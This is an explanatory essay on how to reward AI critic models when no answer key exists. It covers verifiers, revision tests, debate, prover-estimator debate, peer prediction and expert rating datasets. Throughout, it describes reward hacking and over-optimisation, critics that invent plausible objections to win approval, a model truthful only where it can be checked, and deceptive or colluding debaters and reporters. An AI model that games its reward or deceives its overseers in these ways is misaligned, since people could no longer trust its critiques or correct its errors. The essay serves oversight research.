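# How to reward AI critics of arguments and research when there is no ground truth

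## How critics are trained, and which test is missing for arguments

A critic is a language model trained to find flaws in a text, such as a program, an essay or a research plan. Each critique it writes names a flaw and explains why it is one. Critics are meant to help people who check the work of AI systems notice flaws they would otherwise miss. Developers know how to train critics of computer code, but critics of arguments are harder to train because it is much less clear how to tell a good critique from a bad one in the thousands of cases that training needs.

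Developers commonly train critics by reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several outputs for a prompt, and a scoring procedure gives each output a number, the reward. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) uses a common variant called GRPO, which compares each reward with the average for its group, meaning all the outputs for the same prompt. Suppose a critic writes eight critiques of one program, and two get a reward of 1 while the other six get 0. The average is 0.25, so the two successful critiques are 0.75 above average and the rest are 0.25 below. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make critiques like the successful two more likely and critiques like the others less likely. If all eight get the same reward, the model learns nothing from the group. Over many rounds, the model comes to write more of the kinds of critiques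 that get high rewards.

A reward for critiques should therefore track three things: whether the flaw is real (validity), whether it matters to the conclusion (importance), and whether the critic missed other real flaws (coverage). Human raters in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), a study of critics for code, used similar criteria: whether a critique caught a bug already known to be in the code, whether it left out any clear and severe problem, and whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks. These aims conflict. Longer critiques tended to do better on known bugs and severe problems but also contained more invented bugs and nitpicks, so a reward that counted only the flaws found would favour a critic that objects to everything.

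### How a critic of code earns its reward

A criticism of code is easy to check for validity because anyone can run the program. Bottman and Oblomkov give a small example. A function should return the n-th term of an arithmetic progression with first term a and step d, which is a + (n − 1)d, but a one-character change makes it return a + (n − 2)d. The critic reports a bug and gives an input on which the function fails, the fifth term of the progression with first term 1 and step 2. A checker runs the correct function, which returns 9, and the suspect one, which returns 7, and rewards the critic because the results differ. If the critic had invented the bug, no such input would exist.

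A procedure that scores outputs, like this checker, is a verifier. The most familiar kind is a suite of unit tests, which run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. *SWE-Critix* (2026), which trains a model to assess the work of coding agents, uses a simple reward of +1 if the model's yes-or-no verdict agrees with the tests and −1 if it does not. Even for code, passing the tests doesn't prove that a program is correct, so this reward also gives +1 for the verdict "correct" on a faulty program whose fault the tests miss. To cover faults that the tests miss, developers can insert flaws themselves. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, so each program had at least one known bug that a critic should find.

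Rewarding only the verdict leaves the written reasons unchecked. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests the critique by having a second model act on it. The second model writes a program, the critic writes a critique, and the second model revises the program. The critic earns 1 if the revised program passes every unit test and 0 if it fails any. This is the revision test, which rewards a critique according to whether the text measurably improves after its author revises it in response, so nobody has to judge the critique itself.

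The revision test can mislead in two ways. A program may improve on a second attempt without any help, so *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) tries a stricter variant that runs the task twice from the same point, once with the critique and once without. An author may also drop a correct answer under criticism. *ReCrit* (2026), which trains models to handle criticism of their answers to scientific questions, distinguishes this from cases where the answer was wrong from the start. Both methods need an independent score for the result. Without an answer key, dropping a correct answer can't be distinguished from correcting an error.

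The revision test supplies a proxy reward, meaning a cheap score that training uses in place of the quality that developers really want. So does a rater's mark. Where a model does the marking, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a marker gives every output one point too many, the ranking stays the same and training favours the same outputs. Bias becomes a problem when it differs from one output to the next. A marker that overrates confident, technical-sounding objections will teach a critic to write them, whether or not they name a real flaw.

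Training can then continue past the point where a higher proxy reward still brings higher quality, which is called over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studies this where the reward comes from a model that predicts which of two options a person will prefer. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report a recent case in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained a model to answer medical questions, using a weaker model as the grader, and at intervals had a stronger model grade the same test answers. Both scores rose at first. The stronger model's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker model's score kept rising to 72%. The stronger model can also be wrong, but a fixed bias in one of the graders could not make one score fall while the other rose.

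### A proposal and three critiques

Arguments have no unit tests. An invented example from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, shows what their absence does to a reward. The position text, which is the text under attack, is a short research proposal:

> We want to know whether a model is honest. We collect 500 questions that the model answers correctly in a neutral setting, and put each one into a setting where a false answer would please the user more. We train the model to answer 400 of them truthfully and keep the other 100 for testing. If it answers at least 95 of those 100 truthfully, we conclude that it has become honest and rely on its reports about its own behaviour, including reports that nobody can check.

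Three critics respond.

- The checkability critique: "The researchers can check the answer to every one of the 500 questions. A model that is truthful only where someone can check would pass just as easily, so a high score cannot justify relying on reports that nobody can check."
- The sample-size critique: "With 100 test questions, a score of 95% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the threshold is less exact than it looks."
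- The knowledge critique: "The researchers chose questions that the model can already answer. The test therefore measures what the model knows, and a high score is no evidence of honesty."

The checkability critique is valid and central. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) raises much the same worry about real honesty evaluations, that training on them is informative only about how a model behaves in the evaluation setting. The sample-size critique is valid but trivial, since a larger test would fix the flaw without changing the argument. The knowledge critique is wrong, though it sounds plausible. The model knows all the answers, so ignorance cannot explain a false one, and this is what makes the test a test of honesty.

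Suppose the researchers run the experiment and the model answers 97 of the 100 questions truthfully. Both the proposal and the checkability critique allow for a high score, so the result does not help a verifier decide between them. A false report on something nobody can check would be decisive, but nobody could recognise it as false. The researchers could build a model that is truthful only when its answers can be checked, and show that it passes. That would confirm that the test cannot distinguish such a model from one that is always truthful. It would not show how likely the proposed training is to produce such a model, and much of the critique's strength depends on that. The researchers also cannot deploy the model and wait to see what it does. Bowkis and colleagues note that alignment research lacks its true feedback signal, which is whether a deployed model takes a harmful action, because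 nobody can safely deploy a very capable model to find out.

The sample-size critique scores best under a verifier, because simple arithmetic confirms it. A program that checked the facts in the knowledge critique would pass those too, because the researchers did choose questions that the model can answer. The mistake is in what the critique infers from that fact, and a fact-checker does not test inferences. A language model could judge the inference, but then the reward would depend on that judgment, which may contain the same plausible mistake.

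The revision test does no better. After the sample-size critique, the author raises the number of test questions from 100 to 2,000, which shrinks the margin of error to about one percentage point. After the knowledge critique, the author adds 200 questions that the model cannot answer. The plan is now longer and looks more thorough, but it is worse because a false answer may be a lie or an honest mistake. After the checkability critique, the author withdraws the claim about reports that nobody can check, which leaves a sounder but much less ambitious plan.

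If the proposal were a program, unit tests would show which revision improved it most, and nobody would have to judge the critiques. Without such tests, someone has to compare three texts. A reader who prefers the modest version to the expanded one must already have worked out that the checkability critique is right and the knowledge critique is wrong. The reward therefore depends on the judgement it was supposed to supply.

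Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, face this problem in creative writing and research reports, and use a model judge in place of tests. As a control, they compared different kinds of revision on a writing benchmark where the original texts averaged 72.33. Revision with no critique added 0.97 points, revision with a critique written for some other text added 0.55, and revision with the matching critique added 2.78. The content of the critique clearly made a difference, but the comparison doesn't show whether the critique was valid. The knowledge critique also fits its text closely, and an obliging author would act on it. Kim and colleagues have their judge assess whether each critique names a real weakness, so their check on validity still depends on how good the judge is.

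The problem is worse for coverage. A critic that writes only the sample-size critique loses no reward for leaving out the checkability flaw unless the scorer has already noticed that flaw.

### Conceptual questions

Whether the checkability critique defeats the proposal is a conceptual question. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defines these roughly as questions on which people can make progress by considering and debating arguments, even though they have no realistic access to the ground truth (the known correct answer against which they could score an output) and no widely accepted method for settling the matter. Most of philosophy fits this definition, including ethics and the nature of consciousness.

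A question is not conceptual just because it is slow or expensive to check. Finding out whether a chemical compound causes cancer may take years of expensive studies, but researchers broadly agree on what kind of study would count. Mathematicians worked on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, for more than a century and a half and agreed throughout that a proof would settle it. A critic working on such questions could in principle be rewarded, though late or at great expense. More time and money would not produce an answer key for a conceptual question. Many texts, including the proposal, contain both kinds of question. The proposal's margin of error, for example, is plain arithmetic.

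Bowkis and colleagues call a task fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria for success. Human judgements can still be a good reward for a fuzzy task if they are reliable. One of their examples is telling whether a picture contains a bus, which people do reliably even though hardly anyone could write down the exact criteria. Fuzzy tasks become dangerous when human judgement goes wrong in systematic ways, because training then favours the errors that reviewers fail to notice.

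Cooper and colleagues suggest rating arguments instead of conclusions. For example, people who disagree about utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one with the best total consequences for well-being, can still agree on how relevant an objection is. If an author has restricted the theory to finite cases, they can agree that an objection about infinite amounts of well-being is nearly irrelevant. Cooper and colleagues admit that this approach is hard to justify theoretically. They point instead to philosophy textbooks, which concentrate on teaching arguments in a field where few of the big debates have ever ended. Their collection of position texts with expert-rated critiques had grown to 560 texts and 1,461 critiques by August 2026, according to *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026).

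### An early attempt with summaries

Researchers faced the problem of convincing but mistaken critiques before they trained critics by reinforcement learning at scale. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to imitate human-written critiques of short summaries. Readers who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than readers who worked alone. Because readers with critiques might have accepted objections that only sounded right, the researchers also had writers produce summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw and record what it was. Readers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. The writers judged a similar share of the readers' critiques valid, 71% with help and 73% without.

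This is decent evidence that the critiques helped, though summaries are easier to check than research proposals. Saunders and colleagues still list as a limitation that misleading critiques of good outputs may be indistinguishable from good critiques of poor ones. The knowledge critique is an example of such a misleading critique.

Their other main finding concerns coverage. They compared two ways of picking the better of two answers by the same model. One used the model's own estimate of whether an answer contained a flaw. The other used the model's written critiques, with people rating how severe each flaw was. On summaries, the estimate picked better answers than the critiques did, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. The models seemed able to detect flaws that they did not put into words. Saunders and colleagues also suggest that a model might recognise a careless writer's style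 and mark the answer down without finding a specific flaw. The gap varied by task, and on simple addition and reading comprehension the critiques picked better answers.

Researchers have proposed several substitutes for the missing test. Each takes something different as its evidence that a critique is good.

| Source of the reward | What it takes as evidence of quality |
|---|---|
| Expert ratings | A specialist reads the critique and gives it a high score |
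| Rubric | A model finds that the critique meets a list of written criteria |
| Learned judge | A model that has seen expert ratings predicts a high one |
| Self-judgement | The model under training rates its own critique highly |
| Revision scored by a judge | A judge prefers the text after its author has acted on the critique |
| Debate | A judge sides with the critic after an exchange with the author |
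| Planted flaws | The critique names an error that someone put into the text on purpose |
| Transfer from checkable tasks | The critic succeeds on code or mathematics, and developers expect the skill to carry over |

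## Theoretical arguments about rewarding critiques without an answer key

Most of these rewards score a critique by whether a person or a model approves of it. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that training on approval goes wrong in a predictable way when the judgement is hard. They look beyond critics to a plan in which AI agents take over alignment research, including the overall assessment of whether the next model is safe to deploy. They assume that the agents are not trying to sabotage the work, but conclude that the agents could still produce convincing research with serious errors that nobody notices.

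### Why approval can mislead

Experts reliably agree on what counts as success in a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, but not in a fuzzy one. Bowkis and colleagues call a fuzzy task hard to supervise when people's judgement of the results is systematically flawed. They give the example of the aether, a medium through which nineteenth-century physicists widely believed light travelled. Physicists gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. They were able to correct the mistake because experiments kept testing their ideas. Alignment researchers can't count on that, since one over-optimistic assessment could lead people to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

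A bad critique of a research proposal is less dangerous, since it may waste some time but a later reader can correct it. On a conceptual question, though, the later reader has no experiment to turn to either, and the rewards have to be assigned during training. A better reply is that judging a critique may be easier than judging the whole text. To reject the knowledge critique, for example, a reader only has to notice that the model already knows every answer. Other critiques are harder to judge. Weighing the checkability critique requires estimating how likely the training is to produce a model that is truthful only where someone can check, and experts could disagree about that.

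Training a critic on reviewers' approval removes the mistakes they catch and keeps the ones they miss, so the remaining errors are concentrated where reviewers are weakest. As a hypothetical example, suppose that out of 100 critiques, 60 are valid, 30 contain crude errors and 10 contain subtle errors. Reviewers accept 80% of the valid critiques, 10% of those with crude errors and 80% of those with subtle errors. Suppose also that each round of training makes each kind of critique more or less common in proportion to how often reviewers accept it. After one round, subtle errors rise from a quarter of all errors to almost three quarters. After many rounds, almost all the remaining errors are subtle, but the critic has still improved, because errors have fallen from 40% of its output to about 14%.

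So errors can become harder to spot while also becoming rarer, and Bowkis and colleagues need something more to show that training makes things worse. Training does make things worse if we change one number, so that the judge accepts subtle errors 90% of the time. Their share then grows in every round, and after 16 rounds they outnumber the valid critiques. The result depends on whether the most convincing spurious critiques win approval more often than valid ones do. Bowkis and colleagues say only that AI research could end up with more errors than human research after review. They add that models may make mistakes unlike human ones, which reviewers aren't used to looking for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested.

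Their last step is to account for correlated errors. If ten papers each support the safety of a new model, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion when their errors are independent. If all ten rest on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is 10%. The errors of related models tend to be correlated because the models share weights, training data and reward signals. A judge from the same family as the critic may therefore accept the same false objections that the critic does.

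Human reviewers share biases too, and developers can mix models from different families. Critiques also often don't need to be aggregated, since one valid critique can be enough to reject a proposal, and a reader can examine it on its own merits. Correlation still matters when the critics find no serious flaw. Ten related critics may all have missed the same one, so their agreement is weak evidence that none exists.

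Bowkis and colleagues leave two routes open. One is generalisation, which means training a model on an easier task and relying on the skill to carry over to a harder one. For example, a developer might train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it learns to design better ones. But nobody can measure how well the skill carries over without a way to score the harder task. As a partial workaround, they suggest studying tasks that experts can judge and laypeople can't, along with research problems whose solutions appeared after the model's training data ends. Such studies could show whether a method helps a weak judge, but researchers would still have to infer whether it helps the best experts on questions that no expert can settle.

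The other route is scalable oversight, in which a weaker overseer supervises a stronger AI system. Many scalable oversight methods break a hard judgement into easier ones. Bowkis and colleagues object that some of the pieces will still be matters of judgement, such as how relevant an experiment is to a conclusion. They also argue that existing methods have no good way to combine uncertain judgements whose errors are correlated. They accept that breaking up a task is useful as long as each piece is easier to judge than the whole.

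### When inventing an objection pays better than looking for one

Rewarding a critic for the judge's approval can favour invented objections even when the judge is fairly good, as in this small model with illustrative numbers. The critic can search honestly and object only if it finds a real flaw, invent a plausible objection, or stay silent. An honest search finds a real flaw 30% of the time. The judge accepts objections to real flaws 80% of the time and invented objections 45% of the time. An accepted objection earns 1 and silence earns 0.

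honest search: 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24

invention: 0.45

Invention earns almost twice as much because the inventor always has something to submit, while the honest critic comes back empty-handed from 70% of texts. The obvious repair is to charge a penalty L for every rejected objection. The judge rejects 20% of real flaws and 55% of spurious critiques, so the expected rewards become:

honest search: 0.24 − 0.06L

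invention: 0.45 − 0.55L

Honest search now earns more reward than invention when L is above about 0.43. The last column of the table shows what happens if training makes the critic more persuasive, so that the judge also accepts 80% of its spurious critiques.

| Penalty L | Honest search | Invention, 45% accepted | Invention, 80% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.70 |
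| 1 | 0.18 | −0.10 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0 | −1.75 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.06 | −2.30 | −0.20 |

No penalty works in that case, because the critic does best by inventing criticisms when L is below 4 and by saying nothing when L is above 4.

The figure of 0.43 is itself too low, because a critic can combine the strategies: search first, and invent an objection if the search finds nothing. At a penalty of 0.5 this earns about 0.33, against 0.21 for honest search alone. To stop it, the penalty has to make an invented objection worse than silence, which takes an L above 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. The penalty must also stay below 0.80/0.20, or 4, since beyond that even an honest critic does better to keep quiet. In general, if the judge accepts real flaws at rate a and spurious critiques at rate s, the penalty has to satisfy:

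s/(1 − s) < L < a/(1 − a)

Such a penalty exists whenever a is larger than s, no matter how rarely the honest search succeeds. This is more encouraging than the starting figures, but a developer has to know both rates to choose L, and measuring them requires critiques already known to be valid or spurious. The rates also change as the critic learns. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives guarantees for a person checking one model's answer that also depend on two rates, how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. Anyone applying the guarantees has to supply both numbers.

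The model treats searching as effortless, although a real search takes effort and inventing an objection takes little. It assumes that the honest critic is never mistaken, but a critic could easily write the knowledge critique in good faith and be penalized for it. It also ignores the importance of objections. If the judge accepts trivial but true objections, such as the sample-size critique, 95% of the time, a critic that always has one ready earns 0.95 − 0.05L, which is more than honest search earns at any penalty. Silence earns the same whether the text is sound or the critic has missed a fatal flaw.

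### Debate

If penalties work only while the judge accepts real flaws more often than spurious ones, it makes sense to look for ways to widen that gap, such as letting somebody answer the critic. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge in a zero-sum game. Both see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides who won.

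Their example is a debate over where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters pick out one line of argument, so the judge never has to compare every fact about both places. A debater whose opening answer has a fatal flaw should lose to an opponent who can name it. This reasoning rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

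They support the proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory are needed to solve problems. In the analogy, the judge is a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, the program can answer questions in the class P. If a single AI system supplies an answer with supporting evidence, the program can check answers to questions in NP. With two perfect debaters and enough rounds, it can decide everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it would need exponential time.

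Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Alice states how many primes there are below a billion and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, and Bob again picks one that is wrong. After about 30 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime. Alice can't win with a false total. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that for any problem that debates of this kind can decide, the number of bits the judge has to read from the transcript grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

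Some disputes about arguments end in something the judge can check, as disputes in the prime example always do. Suppose the honesty proposal's author answers the knowledge critique by pointing out that the researchers used only questions the model answers correctly in a neutral setting. The judge can find this stated in the proposal, so the critique fails. Debate would lower the acceptance rate for spurious critiques like this one.

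The checkability critique would go differently. The critic says that the test questions are as checkable as the training questions. The author agrees, but replies that a model trained to be truthful on hundreds of varied questions will probably be truthful elsewhere. They then disagree about a probability, and further rounds may not reach anything the judge can look up. The judge's verdict is then approval again, though better informed.

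The difference also limits what the experiment in the 2018 paper shows. Two programs debated which handwritten digit was in an image, revealing one pixel at a time to a weak classifier that acted as judge. Given six pixels, the classifier was 59.4% accurate when the pixels were random and 88.9% accurate when the programs chose them. The programs could choose misleading pixels, but they couldn't lie about a pixel's value. A philosophical argument contains few facts that are fixed in this way, apart from its wording.

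Irving and colleagues describe several ways debate could fail. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and a single debate may not change their minds. Some conclusions depend on many weak pieces of evidence, which are hard to present in a format that follows one line of argument. A stronger debater may tell lies that a weaker one can't refute, so Irving and colleagues suggest using the same model for both sides. Experiments have begun to test these worries with real judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

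### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Experiments with human debaters revealed a more specific problem. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, report that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know is wrong, although neither can say where. Their example is RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. An honest debater can show with a standard test that the number has factors. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing roughly where the factors lie, and finding them is extremely hard. If the debate moves to either claim, the dishonest debater can split that claim in the same way.

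The method works without mathematics. The dishonest debater looks for a supporting claim that sounds natural and has about an even chance of being true if the main answer is wrong. After ten such claims, the chance that all of them are true is about one in a thousand, so the argument is almost certainly flawed even though each step looks plausible. Barnes and Christiano could build arguments like this for all the physics questions they were studying. Honest arguments looked similar, because they were also long and could fail at any of many steps. One pair of honest arguments had around 30 steps each, with less than half of each argument written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater.

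They conclude that debate can be trusted only for arguments that are short enough to search for flaws or robust enough to survive a few. A critic may have good reason to think a long argument is wrong and still earn nothing because it can't name the faulty step. The models that Saunders and colleagues trained seemed to have this problem with summaries. But rewarding a critic for saying that there must be a mistake somewhere would reward an objection that anyone can make about any long text.

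*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives a protocol in which the side arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected reward even when its computing power is limited, but the debaters must write out the whole argument in steps a person can judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to keep the short debates while changing the opponent's task. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, states how probable each subclaim is and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then chooses a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If the prover is right about the direction, it earns a reward that grows with the error in the estimate. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the estimate.

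Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of them is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1, and if the prover does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to 0.01. The prover therefore gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw. An honest estimator can do well this way without using much more compute than the prover. A critic trained on this pattern could earn credit for well-judged doubt without having to locate the mistake.

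The guarantee for honest provers also requires what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ. In their example, two thirds of studies find a drug effective. Overturning that majority means discrediting a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion requires ten premises to all be true, one false premise can overturn it, so ρ is 10. The theorem guarantees an honest prover a reward of 1/ρ^(d+1) for a debate of depth d. At depth 3, that is 1/256 for the drug example and 1/10,000 for the ten premises. Both are very faint signals to train on. The bound on the estimator's effort also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. With ten subclaims, this factor is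 about a billion.

Many philosophical arguments are chains in which every premise is necessary, so they tend to be unstable. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because it can't distinguish correct ones from obfuscated ones. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Barnes thought the difficulty had always been accepting good complicated arguments, and that rejecting everything suspicious doesn't solve it. The July 2026 version of the proof corrects an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability.

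Independent evidence can supply stability, but independence is hard to establish. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum note, works out what happens without it. Suppose each piece of evidence is wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, a majority of eleven pieces is wrong about 0.03% of the time. If all the pieces depend on one hidden assumption that is false 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 10% of the time however many pieces there are, and checking them one by one reveals nothing unusual. Weak correlation also sets a limit. For n pieces of evidence whose errors have a correlation r with each other, the number of independent pieces they are worth is:

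n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.01, this never exceeds 100. These standard statistical results quantify the objection that Bowkis and colleagues make to existing forms of oversight.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, do without the opponent. They object that debate needs two equally able models, one of them truthful, and that nobody may be able to guarantee this. They use a single model that must prove it has correctly carried out a long computation involving many human judgements. No efficient method can prove this for every computation, so they require the result to be robust, meaning that it stays the same if a small fraction of the judgements change. A false result must then contain many false judgements, and random checks will probably find one. If at least 5% are false, 60 checks miss them all less than 5% of the time. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient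 Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, reduce the checking needed by returning the model to a saved state before each question, so that it can't fit its answers to earlier questions. In a test on recognising digits, their method consulted the judge about 76 times, while a direct calculation would have needed up to 67 million consultations.

These proofs define the underlying human judgement as correct, or assume it is wrong only occasionally. If people reliably fall for a certain kind of bad inference, the protocols will produce the answer those people would have reached with unlimited time. Irving acknowledged in the discussion of prover-estimator debate that systematic human bias can break the scheme before the debate has any influence. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, lists good human input among the things debate still needs, along with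 an answer to obfuscated arguments and some assurance that training explores enough strategies. The assurance about training is a separate requirement because a proof that honesty is the best strategy doesn't show that training will find it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues for putting learning at the centre of the subject for this reason.

### Scoring reports against other reports

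Peer prediction drops the requirement that anybody check anything. It pays people for reports according to how those reports relate to the reports of others, and it comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how rules shape incentives. The simplest version would pay two reviewers whenever they agree, but then both could call every critique valid and collect the full payment. Peer prediction instead rewards a report for improving a forecast of what somebody else will say. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use this rule for language models:

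score = log P(other's report, given yours) − log P(other's report)

A separate model, which they call the expert, supplies both probabilities.

Take two reviewers who each decide whether a critique is valid. Half of all critiques are valid, and each reviewer is right 80% of the time, independently of the other. Before hearing anything, the expert gives a 50% chance that Ben will say "valid". If Ada honestly says "valid", the chance rises to 68%, because the two agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.8) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2). Using natural logarithms, Ada scores log(0.68/0.50), or about 0.31, when Ben agrees, and log(0.32/0.50), or about −0.45, when Ben doesn't. If Ben is honest, Ada's expected scores are:

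| What Ada reports | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Her honest opinion | 0.07 |
| Always "valid" | −0.07 |
| The opposite of her opinion | −0.21 |

Ada does best by being honest, although no one ever finds out whether the critique was valid.

The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, works with a single question put to many people. Each person gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. If 30% of reviewers call a critique valid and the average prediction was 20%, "valid" scores log(0.30/0.20), or 0.41, while "not valid" scores log(0.70/0.80), or −0.13, even though it is the majority view. A second score rewards accurate predictions. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think, so that each expects their honest answer to be more common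 than predicted. It is attractive for critiques because it could protect a minority of experts who see a subtle flaw and know that most readers will miss it, though a minority with a shared mistaken theory could benefit in the same way.

Both methods need strong assumptions. The basic theorem that Qiu and colleagues use assumes that the participants and the expert share the same prior beliefs about how everyone's opinions are related. Then honesty by everyone is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing strategy alone, and no other equilibrium gives a higher score. But other equilibria exist. If Ada and Ben both say "valid" every time and the expert has learned to expect it, neither report improves any forecast and both score zero. They would score higher if both were honest, but neither can gain by switching alone. If both always report the opposite of what they think, they get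 exactly the honest score in this example. And if the expert keeps its old probabilities while they say "valid" every time, each scores 0.31, more than four times the honest score.

The theorem also assumes that the opinions are about whether the critique is valid. Suppose Ada and Ben are each right 80% of the time about whether a critique is valid, but 95% of the time about whether it sounds convincing, and half of all critiques sound convincing. If both report how convincing it sounds, their expected score rises from 0.07 to about 0.38 once the expert has adjusted. The rule rewards whatever the reports most reliably have in common, and a false objection can sound equally persuasive to everyone.

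Qiu and colleagues prove a second theorem that relaxes the assumption of shared beliefs. Honesty is approximately an equilibrium if there are many participants and experts, they come from the same varied population, and their beliefs don't differ too much. They also taught a model with 8 billion parameters to answer deceptively, then trained it further on pairs of answers with high and low peer prediction scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert that computed the scores had only 135 million parameters. An ordinary judge fifty times larger than that expert worked less well. A weak expert is enough because it only has to detect whether one answer helps to predict another.

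These results come from questions with known answers, drawn from a set of about 37,000. The researchers hid the answers from the scoring and used them afterwards to measure accuracy. The correlation between peer prediction score and accuracy varied widely by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that beliefs differ less in the sciences, which would come closer to meeting the theorem's conditions. The method is also vulnerable to collusion. With one expert model, the scores favoured deception once half or more of the participants were deceptive, though the scores were more resistant with a smaller expert.

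Of the three critiques of the honesty proposal, the method might well favour the one about sample size. Complaints about sample size are common in reviews, so one reviewer's complaint is a good clue that another will make it too. The checkability critique would score well only if other reviewers had also noticed the flaw, or if the expert could use the critique to predict what they would say.

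## Expert ratings of critiques, and how closely models match them

The most direct way to reward a critic is to have an expert read and score each critique. Cooper and colleagues have studied how well experts can do this on conceptual questions. Their dataset, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), contains position texts, critiques of those texts, and experts' scores for the critiques. The 2025 paper that introduced it describes 951 critiques of 442 texts, on subjects including AI safety, decision theory, ethics, the philosophy of mind and politics. Models wrote 478 of the critiques. The dataset has since grown by about half, but the detailed evidence on how the experts worked and where they disagreed comes from the 2025 version.

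The project assumes that people can evaluate an argument more easily than its conclusion. Cooper and colleagues add that context makes this even easier, and that judging one aspect of the argument at a time sometimes does too. For example, the objection to utilitarianism based on infinite amounts of well-being can be made very hard to dispute. The objection that people's moral intuitions depend on more than consequences is more central to the theory, but it will always rely on intuition.

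Cooper and colleagues also assume that good evaluations of arguments help people reach better conclusions. Their main reason is that people typically reach philosophical conclusions by weighing arguments. The dataset doesn't test this assumption, so the ratings can show at most whether a critique is good, not whether reading it brings anyone closer to the truth.

### Seven scores for one critique

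Raters give each critique seven scores between 0 and 1, following a long rubric.

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much of the position would collapse if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What proportion of the critique is true |
| Clarity | How precisely a careful reader can tell what the critique means |
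| Dead weight | How much of the critique contributes nothing to its argument |
| Single issue | Whether the critique keeps to one objection |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered |

Centrality and strength have fairly exact meanings. Centrality is the proportion by which a position's probability would fall if the attacked claim were false. Suppose a position gives X and Y independent chances of 50% each and argues that either one would make Z true, so Z has a 75% chance. If X were false, the chance of Z would fall by one third, to 50%, so a critique that attacks only X has a centrality of one third. Strength measures how much of the attacked claim the critique refutes. Multiplying centrality by strength gives the share of the whole position that the critique refutes.

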